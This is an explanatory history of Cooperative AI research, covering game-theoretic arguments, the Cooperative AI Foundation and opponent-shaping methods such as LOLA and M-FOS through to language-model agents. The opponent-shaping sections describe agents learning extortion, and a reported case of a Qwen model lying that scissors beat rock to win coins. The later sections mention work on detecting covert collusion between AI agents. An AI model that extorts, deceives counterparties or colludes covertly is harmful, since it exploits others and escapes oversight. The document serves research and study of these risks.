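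The Cooperative AI agenda argues that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some common interest. A third player usually makes pure conflict impossible, because two of the three can gain by joining forces. But counting abstract games does little to show how often each kind occurs in life, and the agenda states only a belief about that, without evidence.

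Machine learning researchers had won much of their fame with chess, Go, poker and the full two-player game of StarCraft II. Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by type, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. This measure is rough because it relies on keywords, but the gap is large.

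Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to add mixed-motive games to the purely cooperative problems they studied, because mixed-motive games raise questions of trust, deception and commitment. These games are less convenient to study than pure conflict or pure cooperation. Pure conflict appeals to researchers partly for mathematical reasons. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the strategy that best protects a player against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. Samvelyan and colleagues gave their StarCraft agents a shared reward for a similar reason, because it provided a clear score. To follow Dafoe and colleagues' advice, a lab like WhiRL would have had to give up the single team reward on which its main algorithm depended.

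### Four capabilities

The agenda groups the skills that cooperation needs under four headings, and small games show why each is necessary.

*Understanding* means taking into account how others will act and why. Suppose two researchers, Row and Column, each choose problem C or D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either as long as they work together. If both choose C, each gets 1. If Row doesn't know Column's preference and guesses D, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. On these payoffs, Row should choose C only if it thinks Column is at least 52 per cent likely to choose C, so Row only needs to learn Column's preference to choose correctly.

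*Communication* helps when both players know the payoffs but can't tell what the other will do. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 1 if both hunt the stag, nothing for hunting a hare, and loses 1.2 for hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag is worth the risk only if the partner is more than about 55 per cent likely to join. A player who can say "stag" and be understood removes the partner's doubt, and then does best by hunting the stag as announced.

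Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma need *commitment*, because talking alone does not help them. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

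*Institutions* are the rules, norms and conventions that shape a game from outside. If the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats indefinitely, the players can adopt the norm of tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A player who defects once and then cooperates again gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1.5 in the next round, so defecting is worthwhile only if the next round counts for less than a third as much as the present one. Dafoe and colleagues also include formal arrangements such as auctions, voting systems and congestion charges. The Oxford labs had worked almost entirely on playing games well, but Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing the game is a harder and more important problem.

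All of this is standard game theory, and none of the four games involves a learning algorithm. Dafoe and colleagues asked AI researchers for training environments in which cooperative skills are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", but did not supply one.

### The argument about names

Researchers who want AI to benefit society already work under labels such as safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, each of which names the property they hope to achieve. Dafoe and colleagues openly argued for adding cooperation to the list. They wrote that labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction" "don't communicate the social goal of the research". They thought that a name that included the goal would make the purpose of the work clear and remind researchers of it.

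This is the clearest early statement of deliberate reframing in the history of the Oxford work, and the StarCraft and Hanabi papers contain nothing like it. A lab could take the advice without changing its experiments, since Hanabi was already a game about cooperation. But Dafoe and colleagues also wanted researchers to change the problems they studied. They wrote that Cooperative AI is not equivalent to multi-agent research, because it would shift attention from zero-sum games to social dilemmas and develop theory that economists and political scientists could use.

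"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also warned that, without a technically precise scope, the label might become an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that took in aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. It listed cooperation alongside safety rather than as part of it, so in 2020 calling a project Cooperative AI did not yet mean calling it safety research.

The agenda's scope proved hard to convey. It ranges over machine translation, cryptography and voting rules, all of which can help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the charity that grew out of the agenda, reported in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) that a large majority of that year's grant proposals were out of scope. CAIF blamed its own failure to communicate what cooperative AI is, although the name had been chosen for its clarity four years earlier. CAIF had also deliberately kept the call broad,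 and every funder receives unsuitable applications.

### Why alignment might not be enough

Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine that acts for them. Cooperative AI focuses on "horizontal" problems, in which several parties have preferences that all deserve weight. Alignment researchers try to give the machine the preferences its user intends. The agenda takes preferences as given and leaves most of that work to others.

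Its argument matters for safety because horizontal problems can remain even when vertical ones are solved. Suppose two companies each have an agent that wants exactly what its company wants. If the companies face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma and cannot make binding promises, both agents defect, and each company gets 0 when it would have got 1 if both had cooperated. An inspector who examined either agent alone would find nothing wrong with it, and better alignment would not help. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy for that year that systems can be perfectly safe on their own and still contribute to harm through their interactions.

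Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher giving his personal views in the Alignment Newsletter, connected the agenda to existential risk in three ways. AI systems with better cooperative skills might avoid traps such as conflict and failed bargaining. Systems that understand people better might be easier to align. And AI that helps people cooperate might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Shah was most optimistic about the third. He was less sure that MARL was the right method for cooperation between AI systems, and suggested it might be better to train a large language model and then fine-tune it with human judgements of how cooperative it is.

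The argument establishes that alignment is insufficient in principle, but how much of the danger from AI it accounts for depends on what binding agreements are available. Companies have contracts and courts, so the argument is stronger for rival states, or for agents that act faster than any court. Firms may also build cooperative agents without encouragement, because their customers will want the gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) that market forces will address some of these problems, but expects others to "fall through the gaps".

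### Cooperation against someone

Dafoe and colleagues themselves raise a more awkward objection, that cooperative skill can do harm. Cooperation benefits those who take part but may harm others. Anonymous markets and reputation systems help criminals cooperate. Bidders can cooperate to rig an auction, and some economists and lawyers argue that pricing algorithms may make it easier for firms to collude without communicating.

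The same skills can be used to coerce. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The agenda's own example, the game of Chicken, shows how close cooperation and coercion are. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a driver who can commit to going straight prevents a crash, because the other will then swerve. But compared with both swerving, the committed driver gains 0.5 at the other's expense, and if both drivers commit at once, they crash.

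"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" replies with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare on balance. The paper argues that cooperation helps its participants by definition, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. It also argues that gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard keep roughly the same chances against each other. Its historical argument is that cells formed organisms and tribes formed states, and that these larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

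The cancelling argument is weakest for collusion. If all sellers become better at fixing prices with each other, they all gain and the buyers pay more. The argument also requires that nobody gets far ahead, which is why the hypothesis specifies *broad* competence. Dafoe and colleagues admit that it works best for coercion that merely transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the example. The historical argument is also weakened by the fact that many surviving states grew by conquest. Dafoe and colleagues offer their answer as a hypothesis and regard the balance of benefit and harm as an open question.

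The agenda also suggests favouring skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. For instance, it would favour the ability to make legal contracts, which need the consent of everyone they bind, over the ability to make one-sided commitments, which can be threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted this idea under the name "differential progress". It wants to fund research that advances cooperative abilities more than dual-use ones, which are equally suited to deception or manipulation. This requires telling the two apart in advance, and a project the Foundation supports at Uppsala University is still trying to work out how to measure coercive capabilities.

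### From workshop to foundation

Dafoe and his collaborators circulated a statement of aims to potential co-organisers in June 2020, and the first Cooperative AI workshop took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The conference's page for the event, *Workshop* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), lists nine organisers, none of them from WhiRL. They included Dafoe, three of his co-authors and Dario Amodei, who went on to lead the AI company Anthropic.

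In May 2021, Dafoe and five others published a comment in *Nature* titled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo, they called for more research on cooperative games, norms and the social tools that promote cooperation, and for AI researchers to work with social scientists. The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had a $15 million commitment. The foundation said its purpose was to support research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity, and named Dafoe and Amodei among its prospective trustees. On its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI describes the foundation as a result of the 2020 paper.

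The governance researchers and the MARL researchers came together at the second workshop, in December 2021. The call for papers from NeurIPS (2021) lists Foerster, now back at Oxford, as one of five organisers and Dafoe as a speaker or panellist. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) page lists two themes: how to give agents reasons to cooperate, and how to coordinate them once they have those reasons. The second theme included zero-shot coordination, described as "a stepping stone for the community towards full Cooperative AI". Schroeder de Witt, Whiteson, Foerster and two others had a paper on belief learning accepted. Another accepted paper, on disagreements about norms, had both Dafoe and Johannes Treutlein, the lead author of the critique of other-play, among its authors.

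Shared staff and advisers soon linked the Cooperative AI agenda more closely to Oxford's labs. An early announcement by the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) promised Schroeder de Witt a grant to work in Foerster's new Oxford lab and named Lewis Hammond as the contact for enquiries. Hammond and the managing director later signed CAIF's 2024 strategy. Foerster advises CAIF, as does Vincent Conitzer, who holds posts at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Dafoe, who has since moved to DeepMind, is a trustee. The agenda was written without the Oxford labs but gained people from them in this way, and the labs' existing work on coordination could at first be described as a step towards its goal.

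### New priorities in 2025 and 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) later became more selective. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave top priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities (what AI systems can do) and propensities (what they tend to do) that bear on cooperation. According to the guidelines, the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and reviewers are "significantly less likely" to rate work highly for impact if it studies only agents with the same objectives. The guidelines also generally exclude work on aligning one AI agent with one person.

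A new StarCraft team algorithm or a better Hanabi player would start at a disadvantage under CAIF's 2025 guidelines. The 2020 agenda had treated common-interest and mixed-motive games as equally promising, and the 2021 workshop had welcomed zero-shot coordination. Dafoe and colleagues opened their case with self-driving cars negotiating traffic, but the guidelines list coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of an application narrower than CAIF wants.

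By spring 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was reconsidering its subject more generally. Advanced agents were entering society sooner than it had expected, and CAIF warned in a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to evolve". The advertisement gives CAIF's mission as making sure that people can "understand and control" how far AI systems cooperate. CAIF had explained in its 2024 strategy that it preferred "control" to "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the job went to Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

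The funding call of June 2026 concerns large populations of agents that different organisations have deployed. It has four priority areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the science of agent networks, including how they fail or become volatile;
- the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment;
- oversight and control of agents already in use.

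Reputation and commitment come directly from the 2020 agenda. Oversight departs further from it, because Dafoe and colleagues had written that methods of control were not the main concern of a science of cooperation. But they were thinking of one person controlling one machine, while the new call is about monitoring whole populations.

Collusion also went from being a possible side effect of successful research in 2020 to being a research topic of its own by 2026. In a talk at the 2026 summer school, Hammond named detecting and preventing collusion between AI systems as a promising area, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Of the doctoral students in the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), one plans to study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly, and another is building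 decoy agents to detect such coordination.

CAIF has also returned to the label "multi-agent", which the agenda rejected. The 2026 call describes its field as "multi-agent safety", and in August CAIF published a post titled "Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents".

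## What did research on agents with conflicting interests add?

Foerster and Whiteson were studying mixed-motive settings three years before the Cooperative AI agenda called for such research. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea behind *opponent shaping*, which means choosing actions based on how they will affect what other agents learn. Foerster and Whiteson, two of the paper's six authors, listed Oxford as an affiliation, though Foerster did the work at OpenAI. A year later both co-wrote the QMIX paper, whose method works only when agents share a reward, so research on conflict and teamwork ran side by side from early on.

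### A conflict that a shared reward removes

The main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, knowing what both did in the previous round. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
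| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get −2, when they would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

If a designer gives each agent the sum of the two payoffs, as SMAC gives all its units one reward, the team gets −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −4 when both do. Each agent now gains a point by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. High scores in StarCraft or Hanabi therefore don't show how the same algorithms would behave if one agent could profit at another's expense.

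When the game repeats, tit-for-tat can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. But both agents always defecting is also an equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates while the other defects gets −3 instead of −2.

Ordinary learning agents usually end up defecting against each other. Foerster and colleagues described each agent's policy by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These probabilities start out random, so on average an agent's move hardly affects what the other does next. Defecting then earns an extra point now and loses nothing later, so both learners, each following its own reward, move towards defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of these "naive" learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost the score for constant mutual defection.

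### LOLA

A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two agents' policy parameters, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. Agent 1's naive update is a step of size δ in whatever direction most increases its own return:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇_θ¹ V¹(θ¹, θ²)

In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts, as it learns, for the learning step the other agent is about to take.

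1. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's next step, assuming that agent 2 is naive: Δθ² = η ∇_θ² V²(θ¹, θ²), where η is the size of the step.
2. It replaces its usual goal, V¹(θ¹, θ²), with its return after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).
3. Because Δθ² depends on θ¹, agent 1 can also work out how changing its own policy would change the step agent 2 takes.

For small steps this gives the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇_θ¹ V¹ + δη (∇_θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇_θ¹∇_θ² V²

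The first term after θ¹ is the naive update. In the last term, ∇_θ² V¹ measures how much agent 1 would gain from changes in agent 2's policy, and ∇_θ¹∇_θ² V² measures how agent 1 can alter the direction of agent 2's learning. If agent 1 rewards cooperation and punishes defection, agent 2 does better by cooperating and learns to do so, which benefits agent 1. The last term therefore pushes a selfish agent towards reciprocity.

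Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for pairs of naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, the average fell to −1.17. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more.

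LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs and learning rule and, in its basic form, the opponent's parameters. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent learns as if it could shape the other without being shaped in return. In one version of Chicken, where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, pairs of LOLA agents averaged about −86 points because each drove straight on, apparently to make the other swerve.

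### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

The next major method came entirely from Oxford. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster wanted an agent that could look more than one learning step ahead and did not need a model of how its opponent learns.

Their method, M-FOS, has two loops. In the inner loop, the two agents play an episode of the game with fixed policies, and then the opponent updates its policy in whatever way it normally does. For the outer learner, that whole episode is a single step. Its "action" is to choose the policy that its side will use in the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. With φ¹ and φ² as the two inner policies, the outer learner adjusts its own parameters θ to maximise

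E [ Σ R¹(φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ) ], summed over episodes t

where φ¹ₜ₊₁ is drawn from π_θ(φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ) and φ²ₜ₊₁ = f(φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ)

The function f is the opponent's learning rule. The outer learner doesn't need access to f because it observes what f produces. It can also score lower in early episodes if the opponent's later behaviour makes up for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each sequence lasted 100 episodes. The table gives the average scores per round from Lu and colleagues' tournament.

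| Learner | Opponent | Learner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS scores better than −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against both of the other learners, which it can do only by defecting while they cooperate. The naive learner scores −2.14, though always defecting would guarantee it at least −2. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperates, then switches back and forth between partial and full defection, and the naive learner always responds too late because it adjusts in small steps.

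Lu and colleagues tested whether M-FOS was merely exploiting slow learning by giving it an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had learned something close to *extortion*, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described mathematically in 2012. An extortioner punishes defection and usually, but not always, rewards cooperation. The victim's best reply is to keep cooperating, even though the extortioner gains more.

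The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained the outer learner with two optimisers and put the better result for each pairing in the main table. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm. With a policy-gradient method, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is nearly mutual cooperation. M-FOS exploited naive learners under both optimisers.

### Larger games and less information

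These games are tiny, and the worry was that shaping would not work in bigger ones. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), by a team from University College London (UCL), Oxford and DeepMind, replaced the two-level design with a single network, SHAPER, that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. In a finite version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER scored −0.1 per round while its opponent, a naive learner, scored −2.8, which is almost total exploitation.

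The researchers also tested SHAPER in a grid world where two agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix each agent holds determines how it plays when they meet. SHAPER earned 22.4 points and its naive partner earned 21.5, nearly four times the 5.6 points that each agent earned when both were naive learners. SHAPER took most of the defect coins early on, leaving its partner mainly cooperate coins. The partner earned some points with those and learned to prefer them. In another game, the same algorithm had exploited its partner.

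Khan and colleagues also found two flaws in the Coin Game, an older grid world that both the LOLA and M-FOS papers had used to show that their methods scale. A practised agent could hold back a beginner's learning just by reaching every coin first. The positions on the board also often revealed what had just happened, so an agent without memory could do well.

Later work has reduced what a shaper needs to know, which matters for extortion because an attacker could rarely expect to read its victim's parameters. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues from King's College London, Harvard and UCL trained a learning rule that, once deployed, uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observes. The rule ranked first overall in their tournament against established shaping methods.

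### Two readings of the same results

Opponent shaping can be seen as helping safety, because selfish learners defect against each other by default, while LOLA agents learn to cooperate without being made altruistic. It can equally be seen as a method of extortion, in which the better-equipped agent trains the weaker one to accept a bad deal.

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues gave only the hopeful reading. They expected learning agents to take part in human society, and wrote that failing to develop algorithms that lead to reciprocity "would lead to disastrous outcomes". The StarCraft benchmark paper of 2019 contains no comparable warning. The 2017 warning suggests that the Oxford researchers were concerned about harm from AI agents before Cooperative AI money arrived, but one sentence in an introduction is weak evidence of what drove the work.

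In the 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues' arguments were mostly technical. They said earlier methods were short-sighted, inconsistent and dependent on unstable derivatives. They presented exploiting other learners as a measure of success. For future work, they suggested shaping trading models, recommendation systems and "any system trained on real-world data", but did not discuss who might be harmed.

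Five months after the paper appeared, Schroeder de Witt discussed its results for a different audience in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (29 October 2022). The foundation was already sponsoring him when the paper came out. He now described naive learning and LOLA as "unsafe for real-world deployment" because M-FOS could exploit them. He suggested that highly intelligent agents might extort by default, and compared publishing the method to disclosing a cybersecurity vulnerability. He also proposed that agents might report extortion to a trusted enforcement body.

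Most of the article's evidence came from the paper, but the article added an experiment. When M-FOS had to maximise the average reward of all players, it led every opponent tested to full cooperation. Schroeder de Witt concluded that fair cooperation has to be imposed from outside when a strong shaper meets weaker learners. The data support this safety conclusion for these games. But the remedy is to give the shaper a team reward, which someone who builds a shaper to profit from it has no reason to do.

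His more optimistic claim was that a world full of M-FOS agents would be "maximally pro-social", since M-FOS cooperates with itself. That result came from agents trained together on a schedule that moved gradually from naive learners to copies of M-FOS. He listed the stability of this arrangement as an open question. Khan and colleagues later paired different shapers in their grid world. SHAPER and M-FOS each earned about 16 points when paired with their own type, but only 7.3 and 5.1 when paired with each other. This is the cross-play problem seen in Hanabi, except that these agents can also gain from each other's losses.

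By 2024 both interpretations appeared in the research papers themselves. Khan and colleagues' ethics statement opens with "Shaping can be used for good and bad" and gives preventing misuse as a reason to study shaping.

### Shaping among language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, of UCL and the University of Bologna, ran the first test of opponent shaping with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They adapted M-FOS and SHAPER to a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of past outcomes. The opponent retrained after every 20 rounds, and the shaper after every 100. In a prisoner's dilemma where two ordinary learners each earned 1 point per round, the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. When they changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the opponent's score rose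 to 2.86.

The models could answer only with a single token, so they couldn't negotiate or lie. The opponent also had to keep training on its games with the shaper, which many deployed models don't do. But shaping may not require changing the opponent's weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, all at Google, trained small sequence models (not full language models) against a wide mix of opponents until they could adapt to a new one within a single game. A second agent then learned to extort a copy of such a model with frozen weights by exploiting its ability to adapt. When two extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

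Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), at Mila and the University of Montreal, looked for a defence. Their paper, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, began by showing that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even those that had started out fairly cooperative. In one of their games, two agents exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one agent as to the other. A small Qwen model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort. It sometimes did this by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled it to the coins.

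They then trained Qwen with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that makes an agent more likely to help its partner when the agent's own recent results have been good, and less likely when they have been bad. The table gives average points per round in the coin game. "Shared reward" agents learned to maximise the two players' total, as a StarCraft team does.

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
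|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (own reward only) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The shared-reward agents do best when paired with each other, but they are also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from cooperation to be harder to exploit, and a new agent trained specifically to beat them learned to cooperate instead. They are somewhat extortionate themselves, scoring 44.9 points to 37.1 against the shared-reward agents. The training is also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

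## What changed when the agents became language models?

The language models in the first opponent-shaping experiment could answer with only a single token, so they played much as the older learning agents had. But a *language-model agent* normally works in steps, reading text, sending messages and using tools, and it starts with habits and knowledge learned from human writing.

### A Stalker and a merchant

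Google DeepMind's simulator Concordia puts language-model agents into written stories. In one story, two to four merchants in Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used this story, with every merchant running on Gemma 2, a small Google model. The table compares one of those merchants with a Stalker from the StarCraft benchmark.

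| | Stalker | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | Learns from scratch in the same training run as its teammates | Runs on an already trained model, to which a contestant has added code |
| What it observes | Numbers for the position, health, shield and type of nearby units | A written account of events and of what others have said |
| How it communicates | Only through its movements | In ordinary sentences, including promises it may not keep |
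| How it acts | Picks one of at most ten actions | Writes what it wants to do, and a program called the Game Master works out what happens |
| Where its conventions come from | The shared training run | Human writing about bargaining, and the contestant's instructions |
| Who sets its goal | The benchmark's designers, through one reward for the team | The organisers, who give each merchant its own profit to pursue, and the contestant, whose code tells the model how to pursue it |

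Several assumptions behind the StarCraft battles don't hold in Fruitville. One experimenter owns all three Stalkers, but the merchants can come from rival contestants. Each merchant has its own profit, so a Dec-POMDP, which assumes a common reward, can't describe their game. Smith and colleagues use a formal model without that assumption. The merchants have not trained together from scratch, and nobody can list all their possible actions in advance, because they can propose any deal they can put into words. Observation is still partial, since a merchant doesn't know the lowest price another would accept.

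Language models account for only part of this difference. LOLA's agents had separate rewards in 2017, and by 2020 researchers were pairing Hanabi agents from separate training runs. A language model can also play a game that fits the old definition exactly. When Dizdarević and colleagues tested language models on Hanabi in 2025, they gave the model the rules, a set of written conventions and the current position, and asked it to choose a legal move. The players still shared one reward. Language models added open-ended talk and, probably more important, the conventions each model had absorbed from human writing before it played with any partner.

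### Language models at the old games

In early 2025, small language models played Hanabi poorly. BERT and DistilBERT averaged about 10 points out of 25 in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*. In 2026, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models in games of two to five players and found that fine-tuning a small open model on Hanabi data closed its gap with strong proprietary models.

In November 2026 Chirra and colleagues had the model write a program to play the game, rather than play it directly. Each run starts in a fresh workspace containing the rules and a request for a policy that will work with independently made partners. The model writes a first version, tests the program with a copy of itself, notes what it tried and why, and revises the program for up to two hours. It has no internet access and can't see the game's source code or the work of other runs. The researchers worded the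 request differently each time, so that two programs couldn't match merely because their prompts did. The finished program plays without the model's help, choosing from the game's fixed list of moves as a Stalker does.

The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last two columns show the programs' scores when paired with Will-Hanabi, the bot that follows written human conventions and scores 21.05 when paired with itself.

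| Model | Cross-play, no conventions given | With Will-Hanabi, no conventions given | With Will-Hanabi, conventions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

The cross-play scores are well below off-belief learning's 23.76, so the older method still does better on the original Hanabi problem. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks what a long series of hints implies. Language models do better in the last column, where a few pages of English bring every model close to the bot's own score, far above off-belief learning's 5.19.

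Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen, gave a clearer win. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) had found in *OvercookedV2* that the original version was a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Agents failed with new partners mostly because those partners led them into situations they had never seen in training, and adding such situations to the training largely fixed the problem. The FLAIR researchers therefore built harder kitchens, including some where partners have to work out a convention while they cook, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms that could adapt during play.

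Chirra and colleagues got high scores in those kitchens without a new learning algorithm. In the larger of the two kitchens that require agents to form a convention on the spot, self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with others. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 and 218, respectively, while Claude Opus 5's scored 209 and 120, so the problem remained for at least one model. In a version of the card game Yokai where players must remember cards they have seen, other-play scored zero. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 in cross-play, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people, though the human figure comes from only 25 games.

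Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for how well the programs work together, though the models may have read about the games. When Chirra and colleagues questioned the models, both Claude models could name all six Overcooked kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and its programs still beat every older method in cross-play. The programs also worked together in two newly designed kitchens. The models still aren't independent in the way that two randomly initialised networks are. All of them learned from human writing and probably share many ideas about what a sensible cook would do, an advantage that people meeting for the first time also have.

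### Is a shared language enough?

Results from slightly older models suggest that it isn't. Hayler and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Chirra's, tested models in nine small games. Some models chose each move themselves, and others wrote a program in one attempt. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games when they chose their own moves.

In the cat-and-dog game, where removing the barrier is Alice's safe choice, the researchers asked each model for her move 100 times from the same position. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75 per cent of the time. When they told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and nearly always turned on the light instead, whichever animal it had seen. It apparently relied on the copy to interpret the signal the same way, even though its own interpretation was inconsistent.

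Using language also meant that agents could disagree in new ways. Many of the programs sorted the animals and the states of the light, then paired the two lists in order. They agreed that "cat" came before "dog", but some put "on" first while others put "off" first, treating off and on as 0 and 1. A partner reading the rules in German might reverse the animals too, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In another game, the agents could meet at the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or at one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward. Either choice is reasonable, but a pair fails if its agents choose differently. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would not face this choice, because it doesn't know what an arrow means.

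Shared meanings helped in some games. In one game, where a hint has to suggest a card through its features, models that chose their own moves matched people's scores and used the same strategies.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents a short common text, a "coordination-friendly definition". This proposal fits the revised problem of Treutlein and colleagues, who allowed designers to share high-level ideas but no code. The first version of the text tells agents to avoid signals that could equally mean the opposite and divisions of roles that could equally be reversed. With this text, the models removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games. But the text made agents too cautious in games where they needed to build a convention during play, and it did little for models that wrote programs.

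The two studies used different models and set-ups, so better models alone can't explain the later success. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in both, removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game far less often than the older GPT-5.2, but its programs coordinated well in Overcooked, where it could test and revise them. Chirra and colleagues found that revision was essential for consistently high cross-play scores, and that weaker models scored lower even with the same tools.

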